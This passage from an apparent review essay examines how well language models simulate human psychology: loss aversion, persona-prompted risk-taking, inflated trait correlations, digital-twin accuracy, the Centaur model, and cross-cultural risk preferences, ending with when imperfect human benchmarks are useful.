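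Whether a model should match human loss aversion also depends on its purpose. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that ten models weighed losses between 0.88 and 1.59 times as heavily as gains when making choices, compared with about twice as heavily in people. Such models would be poor stand-ins for human investors, but not necessarily poor advisers. The models' ratings of how individual outcomes felt did show an imbalance between gains and losses, so a theory in which stronger feelings about losses cause loss-averse choices would not describe these models well.

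### Comparing people and changing a prompt

Studies of personas often suggest that a model has a human-like personality because it shows a human trait pattern. For extraversion and risk, the full argument would be:

1. Extraverted people take more risks than introverted people.
2. A model takes more risks when a prompt makes it extraverted than when a prompt makes it introverted.
3. The change in the model is the same relation as the difference between people.
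4. That relation comes from personality in people, so it comes from personality in the model.

The first premise is true of self-reported risk-taking. The argument fails at this premise for decoys and defaults, because nobody has established how personality traits relate to people's responses to them. The second premise is easy to test and often true, though the change can be far larger than the difference between people.

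The third premise is wrong, because the two results measure different things:

human result = average risk-taking of extraverts − average risk-taking of introverts

model result = average risk-taking after an extraverted prompt − average risk-taking after an introverted prompt

The human result compares people who differ in age, sex, upbringing and other traits as well as extraversion, so it doesn't show what would happen if one person became more extraverted. Perhaps a lively childhood makes people both extraverted and adventurous, and changing their extraversion as adults wouldn't affect their risk-taking. The model result is the effect of an instruction on a single system, so either result could be large while the other was zero.

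An experiment that randomly assigned people to act like extraverts or introverts and then gave them the risk task would be a closer human counterpart to the prompt. Alternatively, a tester could get closer to a human correlation by giving the model hundreds of real people's trait scores and correlating those scores with its answers. If the result matched the human correlation, it would show that the model can predict how traits go together, which is useful for simulation.

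The fourth premise would fail even if the third were true. A novelist can write convincing dialogue for an extravert without being one, and a model that plays an extravert in one conversation can play an introvert in the next. Human personality is also fairly stable across situations, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues found that giving a model a persona generally didn't make its behaviour match its self-description.

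### Stereotype or real correlation

A persona prompt may produce the popular idea of an extravert instead of the modest differences found in real extraverts. The best evidence comes from Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*. They gave models the answers of 816 Chinese adults to 20 Big Five questions and had the models predict each person's answers to nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress and coping. The correlations in the predictions closely followed the human pattern, but every model tested exaggerated them. For Google's Gemini 2.5, they were about 1.42 times as large as the human ones, so a human correlation of 0.20 would become roughly 0.28.

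Liu and colleagues argue that the models filter out the noise in human answers. Internal consistency averaged 0.87 in the models' answers and 0.75 in people's. When the researchers added noise to one model's answers, the exaggeration shrank from 1.55 to 1.12.

However, those reliabilities are too similar to explain the whole difference. Two human questionnaires with a reliability of 0.75 correlate at 0.75 times their true correlation, and for the models the factor would be 0.87. That would make the models' correlations 1.16 times as large as the human ones, but the correlations between the predicted questionnaires were 1.41 times as large. Even perfectly reliable answers would only give a ratio of 1.33. Internal consistency misses some noise, such as a bad mood that affects every answer, so filtering could still explain more of the difference than these figures suggest.

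Best guesses can also inflate correlations without any stereotyping, because they leave out the variation that the available information doesn't explain. The Big Five explain 22% of the variance in risk propensity, so the best linear predictions from them have a standard deviation only 0.47 times that of people's real scores. Extraversion correlates at 0.24 with the real scores but would correlate at 0.24/0.47, or 0.51, with the predictions.

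A tester can tell best guesses from stereotypes by the gap between groups in raw points. Suppose a risk questionnaire runs from 0 to 10, people's scores have a standard deviation of 2, and the uncorrected correlation with extraversion is 0.20. The two groups below are one standard deviation above and below the mean in extraversion. The last row is invented.

| Who answers | Extraverts' average | Introverts' average | Standard deviation within each group |
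|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.4 | 4.6 | About 2 |
| A model making accurate best guesses | 5.4 | 4.6 | Close to 0 |
| A model following a stereotype | 8 | 2 | Could be large or small |

Removing noise from the trait scores could justify a gap of about 1 point instead of 0.8, but not a gap of 6. If the personas have realistic trait levels, a gap that large points to a stereotype.

Researchers could test this more directly by asking one group of people to guess how extraverts and introverts behave in 50 situations, and measuring the real differences in another group. If a model follows the guesses where they differ from the measurements, it is using the stereotype. Openness in high-risk sport might be a good test case, because many people would probably expect a difference that McEwan and colleagues didn't find.

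Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, found a pattern that looks more like stereotyping. They gave models the profiles of 1,571 survey respondents in the United States and South Korea, then asked whether each person would believe and share false claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. The profiles explained 4% to 23% of the variance in people's real answers but 58% to 87% of the variance in the simulated ones. For health claims, belief and sharing correlated at 0.61 in people and about 0.9 in the simulations.

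Part of this tidiness comes from the method. Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of several models, which removes noise, and told the models to rely only on the profile. But neither choice explains why the models made almost no use of information about people's social contacts, even though it helped predict the real answers. The models relied more on attitudes that research on misinformation often discusses, such as trust in science.

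### How closely simulated people match real ones

Simulating people can be a reasonable way to predict which way an average will move. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) cites large replication studies in which simulated and human treatment effects corresponded strongly. In Sun and colleagues' study, presenting a purchase as a pleasure also moved every model in the same direction as people.

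The size of the change is less reliable. Calling the purchase a special treat raised the share of premium choices by 248%. Paying with a gift card instead of a current account raised it by only 36%, although similar changes have substantial effects on people. A simulation like this could help a researcher choose which wordings to test on people, but not how many people to recruit.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, distinguish three levels of success. A model can match the average answer to each question, the spread of answers, or each person's own answer. Shuffling the simulated answers among the respondents would preserve the first two but not the third. Of 52 studies that applied simulated answers, 35 checked only the averages.

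Models match people best on averages. Across 133 questions from Peng and colleagues' studies, the average simulated answer correlated at 0.77 with the average human one. But the simulated averages differed from the human ones by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, about the error you would expect from surveying fewer than ten people.

Simulated answers varied too little for 154 of Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes. In three of Ahn and colleagues' four datasets, the typical standard deviation was 49% to 63% of the human one, but in the fourth, a political survey, it was 99%. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) also found that simulated answers about trust in health care clustered too closely around the centre.

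Models do worst at predicting how one person differs from another, which is what trait correlations depend on. High accuracy scores can conceal this. On a scale from 1 to 7, Peng and colleagues scored a prediction of 6 as 83% accurate if the person had answered 5. By this measure, random answers were 63% accurate, a model that knew nothing about the person was 73% accurate, and the full twin was 75% accurate. Park and colleagues reported that simulated people reproduced real people's survey answers 85% as accurately as those people did themselves two weeks later. But predicting the average answer for everybody can also score well on measures like these, and it beat the language model in all four of Ahn and colleagues' datasets.

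Once Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average answer to each question, the models' predictions explained only 2% to 11% of the remaining variance. Human inconsistency isn't the main reason, because about 61% of that variance was stable when people answered the same questions twice. Most of the stable variance came from question-specific differences between people, such as liking jazz but disliking coriander, and the model captured only about a tenth of it. Training one model on people's earlier answers raised the spread of its answers from 63% to 93% of the human level, but made it worse at capturing these individual differences.

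This matters even more for a model that acts on someone's behalf. People's own earlier answers captured 58% of the stable, question-specific differences, so an assistant choosing between two phones for a user should ask what matters to them. Inferring it from their extraversion would be much less accurate.

### Centaur

The most ambitious attempt to simulate people is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, adjusting a small set of added parameters to better predict the next human choice.

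In all but one experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than specialised psychological models did. It gave the choices people made an average probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for the original Llama (all geometric means). It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed a familiar task's story from spaceships to magic carpets, and in logical reasoning, which they had kept out of the training data.

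*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains that predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person from start to finish. For example, in a game with two slot machines, one pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap after 50 rounds. Someone playing well switches machines soon after the swap. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the player's last choice will be right in nearly every round, but if the rule is used to make the choices, it never switches.

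When Centaur played this game by itself, it adapted less than the original Llama, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all. Namazova and colleagues compared it with a simulated learner, not real players. They did use human data for another task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur didn't reproduce that pattern, although Binz and colleagues had reported human-like scores and exploration in the same task. Whether Centaur seems human-like may therefore depend on which feature of its behaviour researchers check.

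Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to always answer "J". Centaur should have answered "J" every time, but it still predicted people's original choices better than the specialised models did. It probably relied on patterns in the record of earlier choices. It also used the instructions to some extent, since it predicted best with the original ones. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues also found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

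Other critics object that Centaur doesn't explain anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and Binz agreed in The New York Times (2025) that it doesn't yet provide a new theory of the mind. This is a serious objection to Centaur as an explanation but not as a simulator. Namazova and colleagues point out that AlphaFold is very useful even though it predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold.

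A model that predicts behaviour without explaining it can also help researchers find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between products using expert ratings. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple theory didn't, then revised the theory to fit them. The revised theory, a weighted mixture of two rules of thumb, fitted the data as well as Centaur did.

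None of this makes Centaur a benchmark for personality. Its training data don't include people's traits, though Binz and colleagues hope to add them. Digital twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur did worse than twins built on GPT-4.1.

### Which people

Much of the human evidence on anchoring, decoys and status quo bias comes from students in Western countries. Binz and colleagues acknowledge a similar Western bias in Centaur's data. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, so a model can match people well on average but poorly in some groups.

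*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the lottery choices of people in four cities with those of two models from 2024. The models received each respondent's age, sex, education, income and city. In the table, 0 is risk neutral and higher numbers mean more risk aversion.

| City | Respondents | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
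| Sydney | 64 | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 101 taxi drivers | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Both models were more risk averse than people, except in Hong Kong, where o1-mini was less risk averse. One lottery in Sydney offered an even chance of 20 or 0.50, worth 10.25 on average. Someone with the average human coefficient of risk aversion would value it at about 7.30, but someone with GPT-4o's coefficient would value it at only 1.70. The prompt told the models to weigh expected income against potential risks, which may have made them more cautious.

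Prompting in Chinese for Hong Kong and Nanjing moved both models further from the respondents, even though most of the original data were in Chinese. GPT-4o's figure for Nanjing changed the most, rising from 0.36 to 0.95, while o1-mini's rose only from 0.23 to 0.25. Song and colleagues suggest that the models learned mostly from English text.

A model with a coefficient of 0.51 would be slightly too cautious to match the Sydney sample and too bold to match the Hong Kong one. The difference between the samples isn't necessarily cultural, because the Hong Kong respondents were older, more of them were women, and the sums in their lotteries were 100 times as large. Whatever its cause, it means that "human-like" has no clear meaning until the tester says which people the model should resemble.

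### When an imperfect benchmark is better than none

Every human benchmark has flaws, but a rough one is still better than none when the purpose is to simulate people, the direction of the human effect is well established, and the uncertainty is small compared with the errors a tester wants to catch. For example, extraverts one standard deviation above the mean and introverts one standard deviation below it differ by about 0.4 standard deviations in self-reported risk-taking. Even if the true difference in the relevant population were twice that, the benchmark would still rule out a model with a gap of 3 standard deviations.

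The reply fails when even the direction of the human effect is uncertain, as it is for openness and anchoring. Any result can then match the benchmark, which is worse than having no benchmark because an uninformative match looks like evidence.

Human behaviour also fails as a standard when the model's job is to give advice, since there are better standards than the average person. A tester can check whether the model recommends the same phone with and without the decoy, and whether users are still happy with the choice a month later. Human data can still show where users are likely to go wrong and need the most help.
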